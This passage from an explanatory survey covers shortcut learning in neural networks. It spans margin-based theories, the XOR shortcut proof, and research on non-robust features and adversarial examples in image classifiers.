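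Across the experiments, transformers handled unreliable labels better than MLPs did but were worse at learning complex features, partly because their optimisation was slow. Given 80,000 examples of a perfectly predictive 18-bit feature, a transformer was still at chance after 10,000 training steps but learned the feature perfectly with 100,000. A feature's availability therefore depends on the length of training as well as the architecture. The differences between the transformers and MLPs can't be attributed to architecture alone, because the transformers also had about 35 times as many parameters and used different learning rates and regularisation.

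### A game-theoretic account

Batch size may also affect which feature a network prefers. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (Li, Gai and Zhang, 2026) models training as a game between the examples. Each example follows one of two strategies, pushing the weights mainly toward the part of the network that computes the core feature or mainly toward the part that computes the shortcut. The strategy that gives the examples using it a larger drop in their own loss becomes more common. Under the paper's assumptions, the shortcut strategy takes over if every update uses the whole training set, and the core strategy takes over if updates use small random batches.

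One experiment compared full-batch and small-batch training on handwritten digits, where the task was to tell low digits from high ones and the digit's colour matched the label 90% of the time. Colour accounted for 25% of the variation in the images, against 17% for the distinction between low and high digits, and the networks learned colour first. Accuracy on new images with the same colour scheme differed little, at 97.10% with full batches and 98.06% with batches of 128. The networks' gradients differed more clearly, separating the images by colour after full-batch training and by digit after small-batch training.

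Hermann and Lampinen's experiment with strings of bits used full batches, so this account could explain part of their result, but it does not explain the others. Hermann and colleagues found strong shortcut bias with batches of 64. Shah and colleagues included batch size in their search and still found networks that ignored perfectly predictive features, the opposite of what the small-batch theorem predicts. This is probably because the theorem assumes that the network already contains separate parts for the core feature and the shortcut. Li and colleagues did find separate units for colour and digit in their small network, but a network that has not begun to compute a 7-slab has no part for it that training could strengthen.

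### Rival measures of availability

Researchers agree that networks favour features that are easy for them, but disagree on how to measure ease. Shah and colleagues count linear pieces, Hermann and Lampinen test what a linear classifier can recover before training, and Wolff and Wolff count pixels. Lim and colleagues use alignment with the kernel, and Paren uses the number of bits. Paren suggests that most of the proposed measures reflect how much information it takes to describe a function, and so probably correlate in practice.

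Simplicity can't explain the effect of amplifying a feature. Multiplying a feature by 64 leaves its decision boundary just as simple and its description practically as short, yet it was enough to make Hermann and colleagues' networks prefer a less reliable feature. A measure based only on the complexity of the function would not capture this effect, and a count of pixels would not capture the difference between a linear coordinate and a slab. Lim and colleagues' measure covers both in principle, but they report that it can fail to detect one shortcut when a stronger one is present. Their formulas also show that moving a cluster's centre further out raises its eigenvalue but can lower its weight in the trained network, so how fast a network learns a feature is an imperfect guide to how much it finally relies on it.

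Explaining a network's reliance on a feature by the feature's availability risks being circular unless availability is measured independently. Hermann and colleagues at first inferred that the backgrounds in Waterbirds were more available because the networks relied on them more than their predictivity could justify. They then tested this inference by shrinking, greying or obscuring the backgrounds, and the networks relied on them less, as predicted.

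## Why use a shortcut when the core feature predicts the label perfectly?

In many tasks the core feature fully determines the label. The bird's body determines whether a Waterbirds image shows a waterbird, and the hair in a portrait determines whether the person is blond. The shortcut then adds no information, and a network could bring its log-loss close to zero without it. Trained networks often rely on the shortcut anyway. A network may learn the shortcut first because it is easier to extract, but that doesn't explain why the network still relies on it after thousands of passes through data that include counterexamples. Whether this reliance persists depends largely on how the network fits those counterexamples.

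### A linear example

Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, built a task in which neither feature is more complex than the other. Each input is a list of d numbers,

x = [B·z, y, δ].

The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and each input has d numbers. The first is the shortcut z multiplied by B, which makes it larger. The shortcut equals y in 90% of the training examples and −y in the rest. The second number is the core feature, which is the label itself. The other d − 2 numbers, δ, are noise drawn from a standard normal distribution, independent of the label. The model is a linear classifier, and it would classify every example correctly, in training and elsewhere, if all its weight were on the second number.

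They trained the model on 1,000 examples with B = 10 and d = 300, then tested it on data where the shortcut was right only 10% of the time. Training accuracy reached 100% and training loss fell to about 10⁻⁹, so the optimiser was not stuck at a poor solution. But even after 50,000 passes through the data, test accuracy was below 40%, worse than guessing.

Examples on which the shortcut agrees with the label form the majority group, and the rest form the minority group, named for their sizes in training. On new data, the model classified about 90% of the majority group correctly but only about 30% of the minority group. It got both groups right in training because it had used the noise to memorise the hundred or so minority examples. This did not help on new examples, which contain different noise.

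In this task, the shortcut's contribution to the score at first grows 80 times as fast as the core feature's. When all the weights are zero, the first step of gradient descent moves each weight in proportion to the average product of its input and the label. That average is 1 for the core feature and 10 × (0.9 − 0.1) = 8 for the shortcut, and the shortcut's input is also ten times as large. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) gives a similar condition for a linearised network, which learns the shortcut first if β_s(2α − 1) > β_c, where β_s and β_c are the strengths of the shortcut and the core feature, and α measures how often the shortcut agrees with the label.

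A model that learns the shortcut first may not keep relying on it. Once it fits the majority group well, nearly all the remaining loss comes from the minority group, where the shortcut points to the wrong label. Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Memorization*, compared training with and without noise in the input. Without noise, a linear model learned the shortcut first and then moved to the core feature, since it had no other way to fit the minority examples. With noise, it memorised those examples and kept using the shortcut. They also proved a version of this result for very large training sets and very weak weight decay (a penalty on large weights). In that setting, a model trained without input noise predicts the label on new data with probability approaching 1, but a model trained with noise follows the shortcut instead if there are many noise coordinates and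 the shortcut is strong enough.

### Why memorising can cost less than using the core feature

The margin of an example is its score multiplied by its label, so it is positive when the answer is correct. The log-loss of an example with margin m is log(1 + e^(−m)), which approaches zero as m grows but never reaches it. So once a linear classifier gets every training example right, scaling up all its weights always lowers the loss. The weights keep growing, and the direction in which they grow is what matters.

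Soudry and colleagues proved in 2018 that gradient descent tends toward the direction of the max-margin solution. This solution is the weight vector with the smallest sum of squared weights among those that give every training example a margin of at least 1. Later proofs found similar behaviour for Adam and RMSProp, two widely used variants of gradient descent. The outcome in Puli and colleagues' task therefore depends on which way of fitting the training set needs the smallest weights.

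Using only the core feature takes a weight of 1, so the squared norm is 1. Using the shortcut takes a weight of only 1/B, because its input is B times as large. That weight adds just 1/B² to the squared norm, but it gives the k minority examples a margin of −1, so each needs 2 more to reach the required margin of 1.

The noise can supply the difference cheaply when d is large. Multiplying one example's noise numbers by themselves and adding up the results gives about d. Doing the same with the noise of two different examples gives a positive or negative number that is typically only about √d in size. Suppose the classifier adds γ times each minority example's noise, multiplied by that example's label, to its weights. Each minority margin then rises by about γd, while the other margins change little. Setting γ = 2/d is enough, and the noise weights add γ²·k·d = 4k/d to the squared norm. The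 total is about

4k/d + 1/B².

With 10 minority examples, 10,000 dimensions and B = 50, this is 0.0044, far below the 1 needed when using the core feature alone. A classifier that relies on the core feature can also use noise, so the fair comparison is with the best mixture of the two. Puli and colleagues proved that the squared norm of this mixture is at least about 1/(4 + d/(10k)). In this example that is 0.0096, still more than twice as large as 0.0044, because without the shortcut the noise would have to help fit many more than k examples.

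Their main theorem makes this precise for n training examples. Let w_z be the weight on the shortcut and w_y the weight on the core feature. There are constants C₁, C₂ and N₀ such that the max-margin solution has B·w_z > w_y, with probability at least 1 − 1/(3n), whenever

- n > N₀ and k < n/10, so the exceptions are few
- d ≥ C₁·k·log(3n), so there is enough noise to memorise them
- B > C₂·√(d/k), so the shortcut is large enough.

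On a new minority example, the score times the label is w_y − B·w_z plus noise that is equally likely to be positive or negative. Accuracy on that group is therefore at most 50%. A corollary shows that the same can happen when the model has fewer weights than training examples. This matters because many researchers had blamed shortcut learning on models with too many weights.

The proof's value for the constant C₁ is more than five million, so with 100 exceptions among 1,000 examples, the theorem's guarantee would require billions of dimensions. The corollary needs more than 100 million training examples. The experiment with 300 dimensions falls far outside the theorem's conditions, and the estimate of 4k/d also fails there, since it gives 1.33, which is more than the core feature's norm. The theorem shows that the mechanism exists, but the evidence that it operates at ordinary sizes comes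 from the experiments. Not every such task produces the failure. With 200 dimensions and 1,000 examples, the classifier still put some weight on the shortcut but got every test example right.

Weight decay, the usual remedy for memorisation, did not solve the problem. In a version with 800 dimensions, the best setting raised test accuracy only to about 50%, and stronger penalties made it worse. This fits the argument about norms, since weight decay favours the solution with the smallest weights. A network with one hidden layer of 200 units also stayed below 50% test accuracy after 40,000 passes, although its training loss was under 10⁻¹⁰.

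### Uniform margins

The max-margin solution requires only that each margin be at least 1, so margins can differ between examples. Puli and colleagues proved that requiring equal margins stops the classifier from using the shortcut in their linear task. If d < n and every training example has the same margin b, then with probability 1 the weights are b on the core feature and zero on everything else. Any weight on the shortcut would raise the margin of majority examples and lower that of minority examples. The d − 2 noise weights would have to satisfy n equations to cancel this difference exactly, and they are too few to do so when the noise is random.

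They call the corresponding training method margin control. It replaces the log-loss with a loss that falls as the margin grows, up to some point, and then rises again. They tested four such losses on an example with margin m:

- σ-damp applies the log-loss to m·(1 − σ(m/T)), where σ(u) = 1/(1 + e^(−u)) and T is a setting; the loss is lowest at a margin of about 1.28T
- σ-stitch is the ordinary log-loss up to a threshold, and its mirror image beyond it
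- marg-log adds a penalty c·log(1 + m²) to the log-loss
- spectral decoupling adds a penalty c·m².

With spectral decoupling and c = 0.1, for example, the loss reaches its minimum of 0.41 at a margin of about 1.2. At a margin of 5, the loss is 2.5, although the ordinary log-loss is nearly zero.

Pezeshki and colleagues introduced spectral decoupling in 2021 based on a different theory, gradient starvation, in which a feature that the network learns early deprives other features of gradient. Their analysis assumes that training examples are nearly at right angles. In Puli and colleagues' task, two examples with the same label and shortcut have an inner product of 101 plus noise, so that assumption is far from true, but spectral decoupling still works. All four losses solved the linear task within 5,000 passes and gave the small neural network 100% test accuracy.

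Puli and colleagues then fine-tuned pretrained networks on Waterbirds and two other standard datasets. In CelebA, the task is to tell whether a celebrity is blond, and gender is the shortcut. In CivilComments, the task is to detect toxic comments, and mentions of demographic groups are the shortcut. They compared margin control with standard training and with two methods that train one network to find likely exceptions, then train a second with more emphasis on them. The table gives the percent accuracy on the worst-classified group. The first figure in each cell is for settings chosen using group labels on validation data, and the second is for settings chosen using class labels alone.

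| Training method | CelebA | Waterbirds | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 72.8 / 57.5 | 70.8 / 69.1 | 60.1 / 60.7 |
| Just Train Twice | 75.2 / 53.3 | 71.7 / 71.7 | 69.9 / 53.4 |
| Correct-n-Contrast | 81.1 / 67.8 | 68.0 / 60.0 | 68.8 / 61.4 |
| Margin control (four losses) | 79.4–82.8 / 70.3–76.7 | 75.9–80.5 / 74.5–78.7 | 67.8–69.9 / 65.6–67.8 |

Margin control beat standard training in every comparison, and its advantage over the two-stage methods was clearest when nobody had labelled the shortcut. However, each figure is an average of only two runs, and the standard deviation for standard training on CelebA was 9.4 points.

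The CelebA result for standard training also depended heavily on the learning rate and weight decay. Only two of the eight combinations gave a worst-group accuracy above 60%, while every margin-control loss gave more than 70% with all eight. In the best standard run, the loss was about 0.4 in both groups, so their margins were similar. Puli and colleagues suggest that a large learning rate and weight decay make training too unstable for margins to grow, which would have a similar effect to margin control. The loss curves are consistent with this explanation but do not rule out others.

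Lim and colleagues argue that the preference for large margins is not the whole explanation. They proved that, for linear networks, the decision boundary approaches the one squared error would give as the penalty in spectral decoupling becomes very strong. In their clustered data, the squared-error boundary also relies on the shortcut, so controlling the margins does not remove the reliance.

The two results are compatible because the data differ. In Puli and colleagues' task, a weight of 1 on the core feature makes the squared error exactly zero, and when d < n no other weights do. In Lim and colleagues' task, the points within each cluster vary, so no linear function outputs the exact label for every example, and using the shortcut still reduces the error. Photographs are probably closer to the second case, since no network extracts a bird's shape without error. This may be one reason why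 margin control improved worst-group accuracy but left it well short of 100%. Wrong labels are another. When Puli and colleagues trained on a version of CelebA with no shortcut, worst-group accuracy was still only 89%, and many of the errors were blond people labelled as not blond.

### A nonlinear case without memorisation

In *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026) trained a network that cannot memorise, using stochastic gradient descent (SGD) with a new small batch of examples at each step. The core feature was harder to compute than the shortcut.

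Their inputs consist of d numbers, each +1 or −1. The label is y = −x₁·x₂, the exclusive-or (XOR) of the first two numbers, so it is +1 when they differ and −1 when they match. The third number, x₃, is the shortcut, which agrees with the label except in a share q of the examples. All the other numbers are random. The network has one hidden layer of p ReLU units,

f(x) = (1/p)·Σ a_j·max(0, w_j·x),

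and SGD trains the input weights w_j and the output weights a_j together. Four units are enough to compute the core feature perfectly.

In a very short first phase of training, each unit's weight on x₃ takes the same sign as its output weight. After that, a unit with two positive weights raises the score when x₃ is +1, which is usually correct. Gradient descent then increases both weights, and each increase makes the next one larger, so reliance on the shortcut grows exponentially.

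The core feature grows too, but it starts smaller by a factor of about √d. To contribute to XOR, x₁ and x₂ must affect whether a unit switches on. While their weights are small, they do so only when the rest of the weighted sum is near zero. By the end of this second phase, the network's prediction on a typical input is x₃.

The third phase takes up most of the training. A unit's weight on the shortcut, w_s, now changes at each step by about

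η·w_s·(1 − q − σ(M)),

where η is the learning rate, M is the average size of the margins and σ is the same function as in σ-damp. Margins are close to +M in the majority group and −M in the minority group. As M grows, σ(M) approaches 1 and the shortcut's growth slows. The core feature nearly stops growing, for two reasons. The majority examples already have a low loss and exert little force on the weights, and the minority examples are too rare to make up for it. The shortcut's weight has also become so large that x₃ almost always decides whether a unit switches on, which leaves x₁ and x₂ with little effect.

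LaBonte and Muthukumar proved that, after on the order of log(d)/η steps or slightly fewer, accuracy is at least 1 − d^(−C) on the majority group and at most d^(−C) on the minority group, for a large constant C. As d grows, majority-group accuracy therefore approaches 1 and minority-group accuracy approaches 0. The network would learn XOR in about that many steps without the shortcut, so short training alone does not explain why it fails to learn the core feature.

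The proof requires the minority share q to shrink faster than 1/log(d) as the dimension d grows, so overall accuracy tends to 1 even though the network gets almost the entire minority group wrong. It also requires conditions on the width, learning rate, batch size and initial weights. The theorem describes the network at a particular stopping time, and does not establish that the network would still ignore the core feature if training continued.

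### When the exceptions keep a constant share

If q stays constant, the shortcut's weight stops growing when σ(M) = 1 − q. For q = 10%, the network then gives x₃'s answer a probability of 90%, which is how often x₃ is right. At that point, changing the shortcut's weight can't lower the loss, but changing the core feature's weight still can.

LaBonte and Muthukumar analysed this situation for a single idealised unit. If the shortcut has reached its equilibrium and the core feature starts with a small weight s, the core feature overtakes the shortcut after about

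log(√M*/s) / (η·2q(1 − q)·M*)

steps, where M* = log((1 − q)/q) is the margin at equilibrium. With s = 0.001 and η = 0.05, this is about 370 steps for a minority share of 10%, 1,690 for 1% and 11,400 for 0.1%. Rare exceptions delay the core feature in this model but do not keep it out for good.

Their simulations with ten hidden units and 100 input dimensions support the same conclusion. When the minority share was large enough, several units learned the core feature after about 500 steps, and the weights on the shortcut rose and then fell. Networks trained with larger shares eventually classified both groups perfectly. They still retained the shortcut, with some units computing mainly the core feature and others mainly the shortcut. This separation would help explain why retraining only a network's last layer can reduce its reliance on a shortcut. LaBonte and Muthukumar call this evidence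 preliminary because they have no proof for a full network with a constant minority share.

The two theories differ on whether longer training helps. In Puli and colleagues' linear task, the model has memorised the exceptions and almost no loss remains to push it toward the core feature, so tens of thousands of extra passes change little. In the XOR task with a constant minority share, the exceptions keep producing loss, so more steps should help. Li and colleagues found that adding random noise to images of coloured digits made their network rely more on colour, although the noise carried no information about the label. This fits the role of memorisation, but they explain it with their game-theoretic model instead. Memorisation can't be the only obstacle to learning a hard core feature, because in Paren's parity experiments, training on new examples in every batch helped the MLP but often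 made the transformer worse.

### From the proofs to larger networks

Some evidence of memorised exceptions comes from a network of practical size. In *Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, You, Dai and colleagues (2025) trained a ResNet-50 on Waterbirds. Its accuracy on landbirds over water was 47.8% on the training images but 35.7% on new ones, and its accuracy on waterbirds over land was 69.6% on the training images but 57.0% on new ones. The gap was less than 1.5 points for the two majority groups. The researchers then switched off up to three of the network's channels (groups of units that apply the same filter across the image), chosen by the size of their gradients. This changed training accuracy by up to 12.0 points in the minority groups and at most 2.2 points in the majority groups. Test accuracy changed much less, as one would expect if those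 channels stored particular training images.

But this network got fewer than half of the landbirds over water right even in training, so it had not memorised most of them. Puli and colleagues analysed a different state, in which the model fits every exception and the loss is almost zero. The larger changes in the minority groups may also be partly due to many of those images lying close to the decision boundary, where even a small disturbance can flip an answer.

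Neither proof covers a network like this. Puli and colleagues' theorem concerns a linear classifier with fixed input features, and it describes a limit that training approaches slowly, while developers often stop much earlier. If a model has more weights than examples, many solutions have uniform margins, so the proof no longer guarantees that equal margins remove the shortcut. Margin control did help large pretrained networks, but the theorem does not explain why. LaBonte and Muthukumar's proof is limited to two layers, binary inputs, one core feature, one shortcut and training that uses each example only once. Photographs and text contain many features of different difficulty, and a pretrained network can already compute some of them before training on the task's labels begins. We cannot calculate from these theorems how rare the exceptions must be before such a network ignores the core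 feature, or whether a larger model would need more or fewer of them.

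## Can a classifier succeed on patterns that people cannot see?

People can see shortcuts such as grass, water or the colour of a digit once someone points them out, but networks can also classify photographs by patterns that people do not notice. Much of the evidence comes from adversarial examples, which are inputs altered so slightly that people see no change, yet the model's answer changes. In 2019 Ilyas and colleagues proposed that the alteration can change a feature that does predict the label in ordinary photographs, and that the classifier learned this feature because it lowered the loss. Before then, researchers had usually treated adversarial examples as aberrations caused by the high dimension of the input space or by chance patterns in the training set.

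### Robust and non-robust features

Their definitions assume two labels, +1 and −1, and features scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. A feature f is ρ-useful if

E[y·f(x)] ≥ ρ, with ρ > 0,

where E is the average over the data. The left-hand side measures how well the feature's value tracks the label.

The next definition adds an adversary, who may change each input x by any δ from a permitted set Δ(x), such as all changes below a certain size. The feature is γ-robustly useful if

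E[inf y·f(x + δ)] ≥ γ, with γ > 0,

where inf is the lowest value that the adversary can reach with a permitted δ. A useful, non-robust feature has a correlation clearly above zero on ordinary inputs, but its average under attack is negative. The adversary can therefore reverse its link to the label.

For a linear feature, the effect of the adversary has a simple form. Goh (2019), in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, one of several published comments on the paper, considered a weighted sum of pixels a·x, divided by its standard deviation s. If the adversary can move the input by a Euclidean distance of at most ε, then

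usefulness under attack = E[y·f(x)] − ε·‖a‖/s,

where ‖a‖ is the length of the weight vector. Take two features that both have a correlation of 0.3 with the label and weights of length 1, and let ε be 0.5. If s is 5, the usefulness under attack is 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2, so the feature is robust. If s is 0.5, it is 0.3 − 1 = −0.7. A feature is fragile when ordinary images vary little along it, because a small push then goes a long way.

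Standard training treats these two features the same. Both count equally in Ilyas and colleagues' simplified loss, and log-loss does not depend on δ either. Adversarial training treats them differently because it minimises the worst loss that a permitted change can cause.

Goh also looked for useful, non-robust features in real data, using CIFAR-10's images of trucks and frogs. When Goh examined the main directions of variation in the images one at a time, the non-robust ones were also of little use. But many weak features can add up to a strong one. If 100 uncorrelated features each have a correlation of 0.03 with the label, their rescaled sum has a correlation of 0.3. A non-robust feature of this kind need not look like anything, since it consists of many faint regularities spread over the image.

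### A dataset with fewer non-robust features

If non-robust features in the data make networks vulnerable, then removing those features should make ordinary training produce a more robust network. Nobody can list the features in a photograph, so Ilyas and colleagues used a trained network to select them. They started from an adversarially trained network and took the outputs of its second-to-last layer, written g(x), as the features on which it relies. For each training image x, they picked another training image at random and adjusted its pixels by gradient descent, for 1,000 steps, to minimise

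‖g(x_r) − g(x)‖.

The result, x_r, produces nearly the same values in that layer as x and has the same label. Other features mostly stay as they were in the starting image. That image was picked at random, so these features carry no information about the label. To a person, x_r resembles x, so its label looks right.

A control experiment repeated the procedure with an ordinary network in place of the robust one. The resulting pictures tend to resemble the random starting image, not the photograph they were made to match. A picture that looks like a ship may carry the label "frog", because it produces the same values in the ordinary network as a photograph of a frog.

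They then trained new networks on each dataset in the standard way and tested them on unmodified CIFAR-10 photographs. They also measured robust accuracy, the share of test images that a network still classifies correctly after an attacker has changed each image by at most a given Euclidean distance, with pixel values between 0 and 1. A distance of 0.5, spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image, changes each colour value by about 2 on the usual scale of 0 to 255.

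| Training data and method | Accuracy | Robust accuracy, distance 0.25 | Robust accuracy, distance 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original images, standard training | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Original images, adversarial training | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
| "Robust" dataset, standard training | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Non-robust control, standard training | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |

The control network did slightly better on ordinary photographs than the network trained on the "robust" dataset, although most of the control network's training labels would look wrong to a person. However, it had almost no resistance to attack. The network trained on the "robust" dataset classified nearly half the images correctly when attacks could alter each one by a distance of up to 0.25, even though it was not trained against attacks. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) point out in *Discussion and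 Author Responses* that this result rules out any claim that gradient descent, the ResNet architecture or another standard component makes networks vulnerable whatever the dataset.

A network trained on the "robust" dataset was less robust than the network that generated the dataset. Its robust accuracy at 0.25 was 77.33% on the new dataset's training images, 62.49% on test images put through the same procedure, and 48.27% on ordinary test images. Part of the loss is therefore ordinary overfitting, and part comes from the difference between the processed images and real photographs. Networks with other architectures showed the same pattern, so it is unlikely that the images simply encoded the weights of the network that generated them.

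### Photographs with the wrong labels

The more striking experiment tests whether the changes that fool a network contain information about real classes. An attacker can change a dog photograph until an ordinary classifier labels it "cat". If the changes add features that real cat photographs have, a second network that learns to associate them with cats should also recognise cats in real photographs. If the classifier is merely oversensitive to a pattern unrelated to cats, learning that pattern would not help the second network classify real photographs.

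Ilyas and colleagues picked a target class t for each training image and searched for the small change, limited to a distance of 0.5 on CIFAR-10, that made an ordinary network most confident in t. They then stored the altered image with the label t. Almost every label in the new dataset looks wrong to a person. For example, what looks like a normal photograph of a dog may be labeled "cat".

They picked the targets in two ways. In the random dataset, t was equally likely to be any class, so what a person sees in the picture is unrelated to its label. In the permuted dataset, t was always the next class in a fixed order, so all the images with a given label show objects of the same wrong class.

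They trained new networks on these datasets and tested them on ordinary photographs with correct labels. They also used Restricted ImageNet, which groups some of ImageNet's classes into nine broader ones, such as "dog", "bird" and "insect".

| Training data | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered images, random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
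| Altered images, permuted targets | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10. The Restricted ImageNet figures are harder to interpret, because 118 of its 203 original classes are dogs, so a network that recognised only dogs could score about 58%. The CIFAR-10 results also held up on CIFAR-10.1, a separate collection that other researchers made later, where the networks scored 55% with random targets and 44% with permuted ones.

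### Why the permuted labels are the stronger test

The results on the random dataset have another possible explanation. An attack too small to turn a dog into a cat might still make the dog very slightly more catlike in ways that people would recognise. Goh calls this robust feature leakage in a 2019 paper of the same name.

Engstrom and colleagues illustrate this leak with a feature f that is +1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and an attack that can shift f by 0.1. The target t is +1 for "cat" and −1 for "dog". With random targets, the average of t·f is zero before the attack. The attack moves f by 0.1 towards the target, so the average becomes 0.1. A linear classifier trained on these examples can learn a positive weight for f from this weak correlation, and it will then classify every new cat and dog correctly. So even a tiny leak could in principle produce high test accuracy without any non-robust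 feature.

With permuted targets, every cat gets the label "dog" and every dog gets the label "cat". The average of t·f is −1 before the attack and −0.9 after it. A classifier that relies on f therefore learns the wrong rule and misclassifies every new photograph. The leak is still there but is much too small to reverse the correlation.

Goh measured the leakage using the ten features of a robust linear classifier trained on CIFAR-10, because the robustness of these features can be checked exactly. A linear model that used only these features classified 23.5% of test photographs correctly after training on the random dataset, but only 6.81% after training on the permuted one, which is worse than guessing. Goh compares the 23.5% with a total of 88%, but 88% matches the result for Restricted ImageNet. The network trained on the random CIFAR-10 dataset reached 63.3%, so leakage through these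 ten features could account for about a quarter of its advantage over guessing. Goh notes that this is a weak lower bound, since nonlinear robust features might leak more. Engstrom and colleagues accepted the objection to the random dataset and said it was one of the main reasons they made the permuted one.

The permuted dataset also shows which kind of feature a network relies on more. In training, the visible object and the added pattern both predict the label perfectly, like the cow and the grass in the earlier example. On an ordinary photograph of a cat, the non-robust features predict "cat", but the visible animal predicts whichever class follows "cat" in the fixed order. Ilyas and colleagues found that the CIFAR-10 network gave the true class for 43.7% of test photographs and the next class for 16.2%. Its answers matched the non-robust features more than twice as often as the visible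 ones, although about 40% matched neither.

When they used a robust network to generate the permuted dataset, the proportions reversed, and the new network gave the true class in 5.8% of its answers and the next class in 65.5%. Small changes aimed at a robust network do not add strong non-robust features, so the new network learned to match the visible objects to their shifted labels. The original result is therefore hard to attribute to a general quirk of training on altered images. But networks trained on ordinary photographs may have a weaker preference for non-robust features. The attack adjusted each image until the first network classified it wrongly with high confidence, which may have made those features stronger than usual and so easier to learn.

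The permuted result also answers a criticism of the definitions. In the comment on linear features, Goh showed that mixing a robust, useful feature with a fragile, useless one gives a feature that counts as useful and non-robust, even though everything informative in it is robust. Ilyas and colleagues agreed that their definitions allow this. But if all useful, non-robust features were such mixtures, the attack in the permuted dataset would flip only the useless parts, and networks would learn to associate the robust parts with the wrong class. Networks trained on that dataset would then fail on ordinary photographs, but they did not. When Goh wrote, there was still no formal definition that excluded these mixtures.

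### Repetitions and a partial proof

In *Theoretical Understanding of Learning from Adversarial Perturbations*, Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki (2024) repeated the experiment on CIFAR-10 with a different architecture and got similar results, with an accuracy of 77.1% for random targets and 42.8% for permuted ones. When the attack could change only a few pixels, accuracy fell to 54.9% and 16.8%. On the handwritten digits of MNIST, the same kind of attack with permuted targets gave an accuracy of 0.71%, presumably because the network learned the visible digits with their shifted labels. The stronger test, with permuted targets, therefore does not succeed for every dataset and every kind of small change.

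Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026), in *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*, applied the random version to five collections of medical images. On tissue slides, a network trained only on relabelled images reached 59.24% accuracy, compared with 11% for guessing and 88.55% for a network trained on the original data. On chest X-rays for pneumonia, it reached 81.62%, compared with 50% for guessing. They attribute these results to non-robust features alone, but that claim is too strong because they did not run the permuted version and some of the accuracy could come from leakage.

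Kumano and colleagues also proved that learning from such changes works in a simple case, a network with one hidden layer whose training examples are nearly at right angles to one another. After long training, this network has a linear decision boundary. The change that moves an input most efficiently towards the label t is

η = ε·t·S/‖S‖, where S = Σ λ_k·y_k·x_k.

Here x_k and y_k are the original training examples and their labels, and the λ_k are positive weights. The change is a blend of all the training images, added for one class and subtracted for the other, though it looks like noise.

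A second network trained on the altered images gives each new input a score with two parts. The first part comes from the original images with their wrong labels. The second comes from the added changes and always has the same sign as the first network's score. When the targets are random, the wrong labels tend to cancel out, while the changes all contribute the same blend, so they add up. For N training images in d dimensions and a typical test input, the first part grows no faster than d/N and the second grows like d/√N, so with enough images the second part determines the answer.

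This explains how a network can learn correct answers from labels that look wrong, but the proof covers only random targets. For the case where every label is reversed, Kumano and colleagues must also assume that ordinary classifiers focus on non-robust features, which is close to what the experiment was meant to show. The conditions also require smaller changes than experimenters normally use. In a second paper, *Wide Two-Layer Networks can Learn from Adversarial Perturbations* (2024), they extended the result to wide networks with one hidden layer and to any data distribution.

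People may fail to notice a pattern in a single altered photograph but still recognise it in another form. *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) argues that adversarial perturbations contain features that people can identify, and that this partly explains why networks learn from relabelled images.

### Fine detail in ordinary photographs

The relabelling experiments depend on a trained network to make the patterns. In *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, Yin, Lopes and colleagues (2019) found useful patterns without using any attack, and these too are nearly invisible. They removed all but the highest frequencies, which carry the finest detail, from the ImageNet photographs, then trained and tested a network on what was left. The resulting images look almost uniformly grey, and the researchers had to rescale the pixel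 values to make anything in them visible. The network still chose the correct class, out of 1,000, for more than 50% of the test images. A network trained on only the lowest frequencies, where the pictures look like simple blobs of colour, was correct on more than 30%.

Dan Hendrycks and Justin Gilmer, a co-author of that paper, used the high-frequency result in their comment on Ilyas and colleagues' work. They argued that reliance on non-robust features is one case of a more general problem, in which models rely on superficial regularities that may fail after deployment. Engstrom and colleagues welcomed the result as another example of networks learning from data that looks meaningless to people.

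The filtering experiment shows that fine detail contains enough information to classify photographs, but not how much an ordinary network relies on it. *Natural Jammers* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to measuring this. It compares an ordinary ResNet-50 with an adversarially trained one on the 50,000 unmodified images of the ImageNet validation set. On 10.0% of the images, the ordinary network was right and the adversarially trained one was wrong. Removing the high frequencies from these images cut the ordinary network's accuracy from 100% to 23.7%. On images that both networks had classified correctly, a milder filter left the ordinary network's accuracy at 85.1%. The two figures are hard to compare because the filters differed in strength. Images that only one network gets right are also likely to be borderline cases, which any damage could cause it to misclassify.

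Only the robust network was right on another 4.3% of the images. When Zhang and colleagues removed the high frequencies from these images, the ordinary network classified 31.8% of them correctly. They conclude that non-robust features can also mislead a network on unaltered photographs. Some improvement was to be expected, since the ordinary network had initially misclassified all of these images. Even a predictive feature is sometimes wrong, and the ordinary network was still 5.7 percentage points more accurate overall.

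They also copied the fine detail of misclassified images onto other photographs. The classifier gave these photographs the same wrong label in only 0.17% of cases, hardly more than chance with 1,000 classes. The detail seems to affect the classification only in combination with the rest of its original image.

Non-robust features are not the same as fine detail, however. Yin and colleagues found that attacks on an ordinary network contain more high-frequency content than natural images do, but that noise added at any but the lowest frequencies disrupts such a network. This is why filtering out fine detail, for example by JPEG compression, has not worked as a defence.

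### Why adversarial examples transfer

An image altered to fool one network often fools others too, even if they have a different architecture and were trained on different examples. Ilyas and colleagues explain that networks trained on samples of the same data tend to learn similar non-robust features, so a change that reverses one of these features misleads all the networks that use it. If each network had its own random flaws instead, an image that fooled one would be unlikely to fool the others.

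The researchers tested a prediction that follows from this explanation. They generated a permuted dataset using a ResNet-50 and trained five architectures on it. An architecture that learns well from this dataset must be good at picking up the ResNet-50's non-robust features, so it should also learn similar features from ordinary data. Attacks designed for the ResNet-50 should then transfer to it more often. As predicted, the higher an architecture's test accuracy after training on the permuted dataset, the more often the attacks fooled a network of that architecture trained on ordinary data. This was also true when the researchers counted only attacks that produced the intended wrong class.

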